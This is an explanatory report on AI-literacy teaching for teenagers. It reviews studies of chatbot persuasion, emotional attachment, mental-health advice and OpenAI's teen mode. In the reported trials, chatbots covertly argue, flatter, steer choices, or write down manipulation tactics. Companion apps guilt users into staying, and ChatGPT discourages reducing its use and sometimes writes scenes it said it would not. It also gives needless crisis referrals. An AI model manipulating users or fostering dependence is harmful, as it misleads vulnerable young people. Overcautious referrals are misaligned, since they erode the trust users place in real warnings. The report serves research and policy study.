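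This should make readers wary of surveys that link AI lessons to AI literacy. In *Generative artificial intelligence literacy profiles differ in academic self-efficacy and subjective well-being*, for example, adolescents with higher AI literacy reported more AI education. The lessons may have helped, or pupils already keen on AI may have sought them out, and we can't tell which from a survey.

Better tests exist. Verí describes a 20-question test of generative AI literacy whose scores predicted students' performance on AI-assisted tasks better than their own ratings of their ChatGPT skill did. A school could easily give a test like this before and after a course.

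### Trials with a longer follow-up

Two larger trials in China could improve on this evidence, judging by their entries in a public registry of social science experiments. Neither entry gives results.

*Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (Xiong, 2026) describes a completed trial with 480 students, older than school pupils, in 24 classes at three vocational colleges in Chongqing. The trial randomly assigned which classes could use a chatbot in a career-planning course, and which got written steps for making a decision, such as reviewing the evidence and weighing alternatives. The course had four weekly 45-minute sessions, and the written help decreased each session until little was left.

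The main test of reliance is better than the Estonian one. Once the written help was gone, students in the classes that had used a chatbot judged ten pieces of AI advice. Some of the advice was sound, and the rest contained a factual error, ignored a constraint, clashed with the person's values or lacked necessary information. Students got credit only if their action, final judgment and explanation were all appropriate, so they could not score well by always trusting the advice or always doubting it.

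Xiong registered the trial on August 30, 2026, more than three months after data collection ended. Researchers normally register beforehand so that others can check whether they chose their outcomes after seeing the data. Xiong writes that the scoring key was final in February, before recruitment, but there is no earlier public record to check this against. Dropout was also uneven. In one of the tests of reliance, 114 of the 120 students with both the chatbot and the written steps took part, compared with 103 of the 120 with the chatbot alone. If the missing students were weaker, the comparison would favor the chatbot-only classes. The delayed test came less than six weeks after the course, since the last session was on April 1 and data collection finished on May 10.

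The other trial has a longer follow-up and pupils of nearly the right age. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Agency in the AI Era*, planned to randomize classrooms with about 3,000 pupils in grades 7 and 8. Regular teachers would give a single scripted 45-minute lesson on what AI can and cannot do and how to work with it purposefully. Pupils would then earn tokens on tasks that included fact-checking AI-generated content, and could win the right to exchange the tokens for school supplies. They would take the tests within 48 hours and again after three months.

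Testing pupils on fact-checking with something at stake gives much better evidence than a questionnaire. But the plan relies on one lesson, and single lessons about false news mostly had no detectable effect after three months. The registry entry is also carelessly written, giving 60 classrooms in one place and 50 in another and once calling the lesson an anti-fraud module. Readers should therefore compare any eventual paper closely with the plan.

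### Months of ordinary use

None of these trials recorded how pupils used chatbots on their own accounts in the months after a lesson. The researchers chose the problems, supplied the chatbot or its answers, and watched for an hour or two at a time, whereas Maya uses her own account at home, when she likes, for questions nobody assigned.

The closest such record is of adults. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, trained 87 college educators in an online course and had them build chatbots for their own work. The platform kept every conversation, and the researchers analyzed more than 17,000 messages from a year and a half. The educators had learned about AI's limitations, yet fewer than 10% of the instructions they wrote for their chatbots dealt with made-up facts. They usually tested their chatbots on routine questions, so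 74% of users' attempts to misuse them were of kinds the educators had never tried.

What the educators used from the course depended heavily on the software. The platform supplied a template with places for the chatbot's role, its context and the steps it should follow, and almost 90% of instructions included each of these. The course also taught two techniques that had no place in the template. Educators gave the chatbot worked examples in 31% of instructions and told it to reason step by step in 2%. A quiz at the end of the course could not have revealed this pattern. The two techniques may have been harder or less useful, but the pattern suggests that people keep up the habits their tools make easy.

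Estonia may soon have comparable data on teenagers. Its national program, AI Leap, aims to train 48,000 students and 6,700 teachers over two years and to discourage lazy use of AI, according to Euronews (2026). Apolitical's *AI Leap* reports that by March 2026, 7,700 students had activated accounts on the program's learning app, and just under half of them used it each week. The effect on learning was unknown at that point, and findings were due later in the year. The app asks students questions instead of giving them answers, so any improvement could come from the software as much as from the teaching.

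Following pupils on their own accounts would be difficult because of privacy. Clerc and colleagues chose not to collect their pupils' conversations with the chatbot for this reason, and months of a teenager's private messages are far more sensitive than conversations about six science problems. Researchers could instead count how often a pupil asks a follow-up question or requests a finished solution, without reading about her feelings. Such counts may be informative. In experiments with adults playing board games, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, found that people who explained their thinking to the chatbot later played better without it, while those who just asked for the solution played worse. This was a correlation, so it may only show that stronger players ask differently.

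Even a complete chat log wouldn't show whether a pupil checks the chatbot's answers elsewhere, which is the behavior that matters most when an answer is wrong. If Maya closes the chat and looks up the formula in her textbook, the log is the same as if she had believed the chatbot. To find out which she did, researchers would have to plant occasional wrong answers, which is hard to justify the night before a real test, or ask her the next day and rely on her memory.

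## Whether skills hold under persuasion, attachment and distress

Maya can't look up whether a chatbot's reassurance is justified, so whatever she learned in class has to work during the conversation. Researchers have found several ways to make people harder for a chatbot to persuade, but they tested these methods on adults and usually measured the effects within the same hour. Research on emotional attachment and distress includes surveys, interviews and a few experiments, but almost no trials of teaching.

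### How a conversation differs from a false headline

Unlike a false headline, a chatbot responds to what the user writes. Suppose a chatbot advises Maya to drop chemistry. If she replies that she wants to be a nurse, it can list nursing courses that don't require chemistry, and if she sounds upset, it can stop arguing and comfort her. She has to judge each reply as it arrives, usually with nobody else reading the conversation.

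She may also like the chatbot, which makes it harder to doubt. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) describes a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions. But users gave higher ratings to conversations where this risk was greater. A pupil who has learned to look out for angry wording would not find that warning sign in a conversation she enjoys.

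### A lesson that made adults harder to persuade

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word of a text, imitate sample answers and choose which of two replies would earn the model a higher score. Some exercises deal with persuasion. For example, participants produce persuasive messages about losing weight and see how a model uses emotional appeals.

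The researchers assigned 274 American adults to the tutorial or to a video on the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money without giving any cause, or steered them toward a particular hotel. People who had taken the tutorial rated their AI literacy higher (55.2 out of 70, against 51.4), and their odds of being persuaded were 42% lower.

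A 42% cut in the odds of being persuaded is a smaller cut in the number of people persuaded, because odds are the number persuaded divided by the number not persuaded. In the group that watched the video, 32.4% paid the chatbot that gave no cause, so the odds were 0.48 (32.4 ÷ 67.6). Cutting them by 42% gives 0.28, or about 22% of people. If the average effect held for this chatbot, the tutorial would stop about ten people in every hundred from paying.

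The rise in AI literacy does not explain the drop in persuasion, because people with higher literacy scores were no less likely to be persuaded. This may be because participants rated their own literacy, and such ratings barely correlate with test scores. It is also possible that the exercises on persuasion caused most of the drop, which would make the tutorial partly an inoculation against persuasion.

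The result is also fragile, because the true cut in odds could be anywhere from 4% to 65%, the money was imaginary, and nobody tested the participants again later. Persuasion fell for the charity as well as for the chatbot that gave no cause, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial may build resistance to all persuasion. The amounts people paid offer slight evidence of better judgment. Among those who gave anything, tutorial-takers gave more on average to the charity ($72 against $63) and less to the other chatbot ($43 against $61). But these groups were small and self-selected, since they included only people who chose to pay.

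General resistance to persuasion could harm Maya. If she writes that she has felt low for weeks, a well-designed chatbot should try to persuade her to tell her mother or call a helpline. A lesson that made her dismiss everything a chatbot urges would lead to under-reliance when it could do the most damage.

### Warnings before the conversation

In Orchinik and Rand (2026), *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, chatbots argued against the political views of 3,208 Americans in two experiments. Some participants first read a four-sentence warning that language models can sound confident without being balanced, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. The warning reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48%. Also telling them which side the chatbot would take had no detectable additional effect.

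The warning reduced persuasion by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. It did not make people noticeably more cynical, since their general trust in AI fell by less than a point compared with the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. However, a trust rating doesn't show whether people still accept good advice, and Orchinik and Rand leave open whether the warning would also weaken helpful persuasion.

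The researchers call the warning an AI literacy intervention, and a teacher could read it to a class, but participants saw it immediately before talking to a chatbot that really was trying to change their minds. The company could display the four sentences above the chat window at eleven at night, when Maya's teacher can't repeat them. The experiments therefore support a notice in the product more than a lesson given months earlier.

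The content of the notice matters a great deal. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). One group saw no notice. Another saw a prominent label, modeled on the European Union's design, that marked the content as AI-generated. The third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the side it would take, its method and the order to hide its aim.

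Without a notice, people's attitudes moved 12.6 points toward the chatbot's side on a 100-point scale. They moved 13.1 points with the plain label and only 6.3 with the instructions. People noticed the label, since 97.8% remembered it, but at least 98% of every group already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them almost no new information.

An AI course that mostly explains that a chatbot is a machine may do little to protect students. Teenagers who use ChatGPT already know that, and knowing it did not protect the adults. Learning what the chatbot was set up to do did protect them, but this is harder to disclose when nobody has written a secret instruction. As Komissarov points out, chatbots flatter because their training rewards answers that users approve of, so a useful notice would have to describe that tendency. Disclosure also depends on the honesty of whoever runs the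 chatbot, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that its effect may weaken as people get used to it.

### Flags during the conversation

A product can also point out manipulation as it happens. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, asked 488 American adults to seek advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful goal. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of them saw flags that marked manipulative messages, named the tactic and explained what the chatbot might gain from it. People without flags moved 15.3 points toward the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale, while those with flags moved 3.3 points.

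The flags were unusually accurate because the researchers had made the chatbot write down its tactic before each reply, and the interface read that plan. Detecting manipulation from the conversation alone worked badly. Two of the researchers agreed only moderately about which tactic a message used, and a language model's labels hardly matched either researcher's. Outsiders would not have access to a real chatbot's plan. A company with access could block the message instead of flagging it, as Smith and colleagues suggest.

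Even when they could see the flags, people questioned the chatbot's motives in only 4.6% of their messages. They more often argued with its claims or asked for something more specific, and in 40.5% of messages they carried on without any resistance. The researchers worry that flags could reassure people that it is safe to keep talking when they would do better to leave.

In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) compared warnings during a chat with teaching beforehand. They assigned 150 American adults to five groups of 30. Everyone planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to flatter them, favor certain brands and use other manipulative techniques. Two groups were briefed on these techniques beforehand. Two others saw a cartoon dog that barked and questioned the message whenever a separate AI system detected manipulation. One of these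 could dismiss the warning, and the other had to type a reply before continuing.

| Group | Steered choices in which people did what the chatbot wanted |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing beforehand, with a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Warning during the chat, with a required reply | 63.0% |
| Warning during the chat that people could dismiss | 53.7% |

Only the dismissable warning clearly worked better than no help. Half of the people without help chose a worse-rated, more expensive hotel that the chatbot favored, compared with 13% of those who saw the warning. But the briefings came close to a clear effect, and with 30 people in each group, a six-point gap between a briefing and a warning could easily be chance. So the trial supports using warnings, but it doesn't show that lessons fail.

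Participants could click an icon to flag any message they thought manipulative, but 80% never did, and neither the briefings nor the warnings clearly changed that. When the chatbot's suggestion came with flattery, people followed it 77% of the time but flagged the flattery only 4% of the time. The dismissable warning changed what people chose without making them better at identifying manipulation, so a quiz on manipulation would not have shown its benefit.

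The dog's detector matched the script on about 80% of the chatbot's replies and raised roughly four false alarms per person. It probably did better than the detector that Smith and colleagues tried because Poonsiriwong and colleagues scripted fairly obvious manipulation. A real chatbot's flattery might be harder to separate from ordinary politeness.

These trials test quite different kinds of help, though their titles and summaries often describe them in similar terms.

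| What people received | Kind of help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play tutorial (Fan and colleagues) | Lesson | Odds of being persuaded 42% lower |
| Briefing on manipulative techniques (Poonsiriwong and colleagues) | Lesson | About 12 points less compliance, possibly chance |
| Four sentences before the chat (Orchinik and Rand) | Warning | Attitude change 48% smaller |
| Plain AI label (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Product feature | No meaningful effect |
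| Disclosure of the chatbot's instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Product feature | Attitude change halved |
| Dismissable warnings in the chat (Poonsiriwong and colleagues) | Product feature | 18 points less compliance |
| Flags based on the chatbot's plan (Smith and colleagues) | Product feature | Belief change 78% smaller |

The percentages measure different things and don't rank the methods.

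### Persuasion over eight weeks of ordinary use

In all these trials, the researchers made sure that a persuasive conversation took place, but outside a study people choose their own subjects. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of normal use, some participants got a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever an opening came up naturally.

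Eight weeks of using a chatbot modified to persuade people covertly moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (SD). Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, which moved their attitudes by 0.36 SD. Velez and colleagues estimate that, on a yes-or-no question about a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would change about 1 vote in 100 and the open conversation about 21 in 100.

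One reason is that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the modified chatbot had seen it mention basic income, although the researchers had chosen a topic that touches on jobs, money and AI. They then added economic news and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, but 40% still never encountered it. If those people were unaffected, the average effect on the others was:

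0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD

That is still about a sixth of the effect of one open conversation, so rarity explains part of the gap. The rest probably comes from the difference between a passing remark and a sustained argument.

The protections probably shrink in ordinary use as well. A warning that halves a 0.36 SD effect in an arranged conversation is impressive, but halving a 0.034 SD effect would be hard to detect. Lessons and warnings may therefore have less political persuasion to prevent than the laboratory studies suggest, at least with adults and a chatbot that avoids being noticed.

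Maya's situation is different because she asks about the test herself, so the chatbot doesn't need to find an opening to influence how she feels about it. The field experiment is good reason to worry less about hidden political campaigns, but it provides little evidence about personal advice, where the user starts the conversation and wants an answer.

### Reasoning when calm and when upset

Teenagers might also apply less of what they were taught when under pressure than adults do. The psychologist Laurence Steinberg and his colleagues distinguish "cold" thinking, done calmly and with time to consider, from "hot" thinking, done when excited, upset or among friends. In their view, cold thinking matures years before hot thinking.

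The largest test, *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues, 2019), covered 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. Scores on basic mental abilities such as memory reached adult levels at around 16, but measures of self-restraint such as impulse control did not until after 18. In an earlier experiment, *Peer Influence on Risk Taking, Risk Preference, and Risky Decision Making in Adolescence and Adulthood* (Gardner and Steinberg, 2005), 306 people played a driving game alone or with friends present. Having friends present led people to take more risks, and the effect was stronger among teenagers and young adults than among older adults.

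If this is right, a classroom test measures how pupils think in the conditions that suit them best. A 17-year-old could score as well as an adult on a morning quiz about chatbots but use the skill less reliably when she is frightened at night. At 14, Maya would be behind adults in both kinds of thinking.

Other psychologists dispute how well the evidence supports this picture. Fischer, Stein and Heikkinen (2009), in *Narrow Assessments Misrepresent Development and Misguide Policy*, argue that a few tests can't establish a single age at which reasoning matures, because the same person's abilities vary widely with the task and the support available. *A Meta-Analysis on Age Differences in Risky Decision Making* (Defoe, Dubas and colleagues, 2015) found that adolescents took more risks than adults but about as many as children, which doesn't fit the idea that risk-taking peaks in the mid-teens.

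In *Beyond Stereotypes of Adolescent Risk Taking*, Romer, Reyna and Satterthwaite (2017) argue instead that much of what looks like poor self-control is exploration by people who lack experience. If a teenager mainly lacks experience, guided practice with emotional conversations could help her a great deal. If strong feelings stop her from using a skill she already has, more lessons will add little and someone else must protect her at that moment.

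None of these studies involved chatbots, which might calm a teenager down instead of exciting her the way friends in a car can. To settle the question, researchers would have to teach pupils a skill and then see whether they used it when upset, which is difficult to do ethically with 14-year-olds.

### Why some teenagers grow close to chatbots

AI companions, such as the popular Character.AI and Replika, are chatbots that play the part of a friend, partner or character. About three-quarters of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used one by 2025, according to a survey that Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) cite in *I am here for you*. That figure includes teenagers who used general chatbots such as ChatGPT to talk about their day or share feelings.

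Kim and colleagues tested how much a chatbot's manner matters by showing 284 American children aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, two conversations in which a chatbot advised a pupil whose classmates had ignored her ideas. The advice was much the same in both. In one, the chatbot was warm and personal, telling the pupil that it cared and would always be there. In the other, it was supportive but more neutral, and mentioned that AI doesn't experience feelings.

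Among the children who gave a preference or liked both equally, 67% preferred the warm chatbot and 14% the neutral one. Among parents, the figures were 53% and 29%. On scales from 1 to 5, children felt closer to the warm chatbot (3.62 against 2.83) and trusted it somewhat more (3.95 against 3.64), but did not find it clearly more helpful. Younger children trusted the warm chatbot more than older ones did, although age accounted for only about 2% of the differences in trust.

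Children who preferred the warm version also had poorer family relationships, by about half a standard deviation, and more anxiety than those who preferred the neutral one. The study can't show whether loneliness and worry draw children to a warm chatbot, and reading two short scripts is very different from months of private conversation. But it suggests that the pupils who most need a lesson on attachment may be the least willing to hear it. It also shows that a company can reduce the feeling of closeness by changing the chatbot's style, without teaching the child anything.

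Users' accounts show why closeness is hard to classify as good or bad. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) analyzed Reddit discussions about teenagers and AI companions. People described companions as a place to confide, explore identity and rehearse relationships at any hour. Reddit posts can't show how common these experiences are, because people with strong feelings are more likely to post.

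*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) presents young adults' accounts of their romantic relationships with AI companions. One woman who broke down from stress before an exam felt at peace after messages from her companion. Another took her medication more regularly because her companion reminded her. A man whose companion helped him manage stress stopped taking his medication and gave up therapy. A lesson telling all three to avoid emotional conversations with AI would have been good advice for at most one of them.

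Evidence on dependence is mixed too. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes a study that found patterns of emotional dependence in 582 posts about mental health by Replika users. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a 21-day trial in which researchers assigned 183 people to chat daily with an AI companion or play word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. Both findings may be right, since an experiment that assigns people to a companion can miss those who seek one out because they are lonely.

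The same paper cites an audit of six major companion apps. When users said goodbye, five of the apps sent manipulative messages, including appeals to guilt and the fear of missing out, which kept people talking for longer. Leaving a conversation is one of the simplest skills a lesson could teach, and these apps made it harder.

### Asking a chatbot about sadness, anger or nerves

In RAND's two surveys of people aged 12 to 21, 13.1% and then 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. The surveys also allow a rough estimate for minors alone. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey of 1,058 people in February and March 2025. So that 12-year-olds would understand, the survey asked about seeking advice or help when feeling sad, angry or nervous. Among those aged 18 to 21, 22.2% had done so.

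McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed 1,009 people that November, and the figure for those aged 18 to 21 was 24.1%. Subtracting this older group, which made up 37% of the first survey, after weighting, and 40.4% of the second, leaves the 12- to 17-year-olds, who are closer to Maya:

First survey: (13.1 − 0.37 × 22.2) ÷ 0.63 ≈ 8%

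Second survey: (19.2 − 0.404 × 24.1) ÷ 0.596 ≈ 16%

So the share of minors who had ever done this may have doubled in about nine months. The true rise could be smaller, because the second survey also asked about feeling stressed, which is common before a test, and the first included only 147 people over 17.

Regular use didn't grow in the same way. Among young people who had sought such advice, 65.5% did so at least monthly in the first survey and 42.8% in the second, or about 8.6% and 8.2% of all young people. The growth seems to have come from people who tried it once or occasionally, and they may never think they need a lesson about it.

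In the second survey, people who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the past six months were more likely than respondents overall to have also asked a chatbot (27.7% against 19.2%), so chatbots are not simply replacing doctors. But only 16.4% of those who had asked a chatbot had told a trusted adult, such as a parent, teacher or doctor. Neither survey examined whether the advice was good.

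### Which lessons researchers have tested for these risks

For persuasion, researchers have tested the role-play tutorial and the AI Watchdog briefings, but only on adults and without follow-up. For emotional attachment and distress, no completed trial of a lesson appears to have been published, although a small one could easily have been missed. The closest study is an exploratory one of AI literacy training, cited in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), which concerns how much people trust a chatbot and treat it as human, rather than dependence or distress.

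Komissarov argues that telling pupils about flattery isn't enough and that they need to experience it in a controlled setting, so that they notice how pleasant it is to be wrongly agreed with. He has taught adults this way but has run no trial, and he acknowledges that his course deals more with the mistakes people make with AI than with their emotional relationships to it. He suggests that understanding how a model works might make people less attached to it, but he knows of no evidence that it does.

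Chen, Hu and Liu (2026) registered a trial, *Guiding Adolescents' Appropriate Use of AI for Emotional Support*, in April 2026, with an end date of December 2027. They plan to teach 300 students how to use AI for emotional support, compare them with 200 others, and follow both groups for several months. Teaching students to use chatbots well, rather than warning them off, fits what the surveys show about their behavior. The follow-up would also be far longer than in any of the persuasion trials.

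The design could make the results hard to interpret. The 500 students come from only four classes. The registry entry lists the student as the unit of random assignment but also describes the assignment as clustered, which usually means by whole class. If the researchers assign whole classes, one popular teacher or one bad term could produce a difference that looks like an effect of the lessons. If they assign individual students, classmates may pass the advice to one another.

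The main outcomes are the students' own reports of their feelings and their educational results, such as grades. A student could feel better because a chatbot comforts her every night, and that would count as a success in the trial. The entry lists no measure of dependence on the chatbot, or of whether struggling students tell an adult.

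## How chatbots are limited for under-18s, and what tests found

For a chatbot's built-in limits to protect Maya, the company must work out that she is a minor, change how the chatbot behaves with her, notice a worrying message, answer it well and perhaps tell a parent. The best-documented example is ChatGPT for Teens, which an advocacy group tested before and after its launch in August 2026. ChatGPT reliably refused sexual roleplay and generally withheld dangerous instructions. It was much less reliable at recognizing teenagers, referring them to professional help and alerting their parents.

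### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 18, 2026) describes a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. This version is a set of instructions, filters and settings rather than a separate app or model. It switches on when a user gives an age under 18 or OpenAI's software estimates that they are under 18.

OpenAI promised reminders that would direct teenagers to Study mode, which asks guiding questions instead of giving answers, when they tried to skip an assignment. Parents could also set Study Hours, when new chats would start in that mode. The company promised extra protections around self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and sexual content, and added eating disorders to the subjects that could trigger an alert to a parent. ChatGPT was also not supposed to use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has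 feelings.

In the same announcement, OpenAI described a partnership with an organization called CodeAI to help teenagers learn how AI works and how to question it. So OpenAI did not present its safeguards as a substitute for lessons.

Some of the features arrived late. The eating-disorder alerts went live on September 10, and others took more than four weeks.

### How the testers worked

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports the results of more than 4,000 prompts. The group's Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT in July and early August on accounts registered to teenagers. After the new teen mode launched, the institute sent the same prompts from accounts in that mode between August 25 and September 28.

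The mental health test used 390 different prompts written as a teenager might write them. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that the answers to 201 of them should include a crisis resource, such as a hotline. Testers then recorded what each answer contained, and at least three clinical experts judged its quality.

This is a careful design for a consumer test, but it has weaknesses, most of which the group acknowledges. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so teen mode may not have caused every difference. The group did not measure how often its scorers agreed, and all the accounts were in the San Francisco Bay Area. The testers were adults following scripts, whereas real teenagers may hint at a problem for weeks before naming it.

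Common Sense Media campaigns as well as testing products, and it used these results to call on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT. It also takes money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it rates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). These interests conflict, but they don't cancel out, because a group that campaigns for stricter limits still has a reason to put its most alarming number first. Its counts of what ChatGPT did are more useful than its overall verdict of "Unacceptable Risk". That verdict is not an average, and one severe harm occurring often enough can decide it, according to Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*.

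### Working out who is under 18

A company can ask users their age, estimate it or require proof. Asking is cheap, and it works for teenagers who answer honestly. ChatGPT never asked the testers to prove the ages they gave.

Since January 2026, OpenAI has also estimated users' ages. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the signals it uses, including how long an account has existed, when its owner is usually active and what age the owner gave. *Age prediction in ChatGPT* (OpenAI) adds the general topics a person talks about. OpenAI says it defaults to the safer version of ChatGPT when it is unsure of a user's age.

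Proof of age is mainly for adults whom the software has wrongly classified as teenagers. They can send a selfie or an identity document to an outside company, Persona, which deletes it within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. When OpenAI announced the plan, it called the checks a worthwhile "privacy compromise for adults," according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*. A 14-year-old who claims to be 19 usually isn't asked for proof unless the software flags her as a possible minor.

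The age-estimation software sometimes mistakes minors for adults and adults for minors. At times it classed about 12% of minors as adults, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. About 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, so up to 12 million minors could go unrecognized. The true number is probably lower, because the software doesn't have to estimate the age of teenagers who give their real one.

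Adults complain of the opposite error. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes paying customers who found themselves in teen mode, and suggests that new accounts and late-night use might be enough to raise suspicion. It gives no error rate, but a small one would affect many people. ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users, so roughly 900 million of them are adults. Suppose the software recognized 88% of the 100 million minors and wrongly flagged 5% of the adults (an invented figure):

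minors in teen mode: 100 million × 0.88 = 88 million

adults in teen mode: 900 million × 0.05 = 45 million

A third of the people in teen mode would then be adults. OpenAI could identify more minors by having the software flag users on weaker evidence, but it would also flag more adults, who would have to accept the limits, prove their age by showing their face or a document, or leave.

To test ChatGPT's age estimates, Common Sense Media's testers set up several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and wrote like middle school pupils. They sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, and in some they gave their age as 13. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged that age in its replies, but it did not move any of the accounts into teen mode.

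OpenAI responded in *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says* (Fried, 2026) that it deliberately relies on several signals instead of accepting what a user claims, that an estimate can take up to two weeks, and that users get some weaker protections in the meantime. A seven-day test therefore can't show that the software would never have recognized these accounts. There is also good reason not to reclassify an account over one sentence, since a parent or teacher might write as a child. But two weeks is a long time for a 13-year-old to use the adult version, and her family could easily take a reply that mentions her age as a sign that the teen protections are on.

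### Changing how the chatbot behaves

Once a company has recognized a minor, it can give the model different instructions or train it to behave differently with young users. OpenAI added principles for under-18s to its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. They start with a commitment to put teenagers' safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals. Under the version that accompanied the August launch, the model should not claim consciousness or suggest that it has personal feelings for a young user.

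A model may not follow its written principles. Common Sense Media sent 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and growing up from the accounts of a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, before and after the launch. Most answers hardly changed, and several were nearly identical word for word. ChatGPT still named a favorite color. When a tester wrote that friends thought she talked to it too much, it answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

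The favorite color seems harmless, and few teenagers would be misled by it. The other reply matters more because it weakens the influence of friends who are trying to help. ChatGPT reliably suggested a trusted adult when the risk came from a stranger online or an aggressive brother, but rarely when the risk was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT. Kim and colleagues' experiment with warm and neutral chatbots suggests that changing the chatbot's style would weaken that attachment.

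OpenAI also lets teenagers make the chatbot friendlier, warmer and more enthusiastic. Before the tests, Torney and Radesky wrote in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that this might conflict with the rule against encouraging dependence. The testers did not change these settings, so the 168 answers show only the default style.

Teen mode also seems to treat all teenagers alike. The testers found no meaningful difference between what a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old received, although reading ability and independence change a great deal across the ages OpenAI's rules cover.

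### Screening, refusing and redirecting

Companies often add a classifier, a separate program that judges whether messages fall into a forbidden category. Its quality depends on how clearly the category is defined. When OpenAI released sample teen safety policies for other developers, it described writing these definitions as one of developers' biggest difficulties. If a definition is too broad, the classifier blocks harmless conversations, and if it is too narrow, the classifier misses harmful ones that use unexpected words.

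ChatGPT for Teens did best at refusing harmful requests. It refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay in the test, both before and after the launch. It generally did not provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food, and it refused to help a user hide signs of an eating disorder from her mother. An earlier test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, another campaigning group, found that ChatGPT gave teenagers dangerous advice, according to FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*. The contrast is encouraging, but it doesn't prove an improvement because the two groups used different prompts.

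Refusals were weaker when the content was less explicit. When asked to act out violent scenes, ChatGPT sometimes stated a limit and then wrote the scene anyway. In some exchanges, it played a romantic partner without an openly romantic request. It also referred a 13-year-old to a pediatrician about her periods but then offered to assess the matter itself, which made the referral look optional.

Stricter enforcement would also block some harmless uses. OpenAI's rule forbids first-person violent roleplay for under-18s even when it is not graphic. Taken literally, it would stop a pupil from rehearsing the duel in *Romeo and Juliet* with ChatGPT playing Tybalt. Some of the scenes the testers counted as failures may have been no worse than what teenagers read in English class.

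In the assessment, ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in response to 27 of the 30 prompts about ADHD, a common attention disorder, although the psychiatrists judged that none of them called for one. Common Sense Media worries that teenagers who keep seeing needless referrals will stop reading them. Pupils can likewise stop listening to a teacher who warns them about everything.

Chatbots protect teenagers' private information mostly through settings and reminders. OpenAI announced a reminder that appears before a teenager uploads a sensitive image. A news report had also described a warning that appears before users share personal details, but the testers could not trigger it by typing in such details. OpenAI can use teenagers' conversations to train its models, as it can adults', unless the teenager or a linked parent turns that setting off. A pupil like Maya therefore still needs to know which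 private details not to type.

### Answering a teenager in crisis

The table shows what ChatGPT's answers contained when the psychiatrists had decided that a prompt called for a crisis resource.

| Content of the answer | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Any crisis resource (a hotline, a specific professional or general medical help) | 77% | 74% |
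| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" or "call 911" | 88% | 78% |
| At least one question to the user | Nearly all | 13% |

Common Sense Media's headline finding, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals, comes from the second row. After the launch, 26% of answers contained no crisis resource, compared with 23% before it. That difference is about six prompts out of 201 and could easily be chance.

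"Missed" also sounds worse than it was, because the group did not count a trusted adult as a crisis resource. Of every 100 answers, 26 lacked a crisis resource but only 6 failed to encourage the user to talk to an adult, so at least 20 of those 26 gave that encouragement. For a girl who has told nobody for weeks, advice to tell her mother may be more useful than a phone number.

The fall in hotline referrals is harder to explain away, and it was very uneven.

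| Subject of the prompt | Named a hotline before the launch | Named a hotline after the launch |
|---|---|---|
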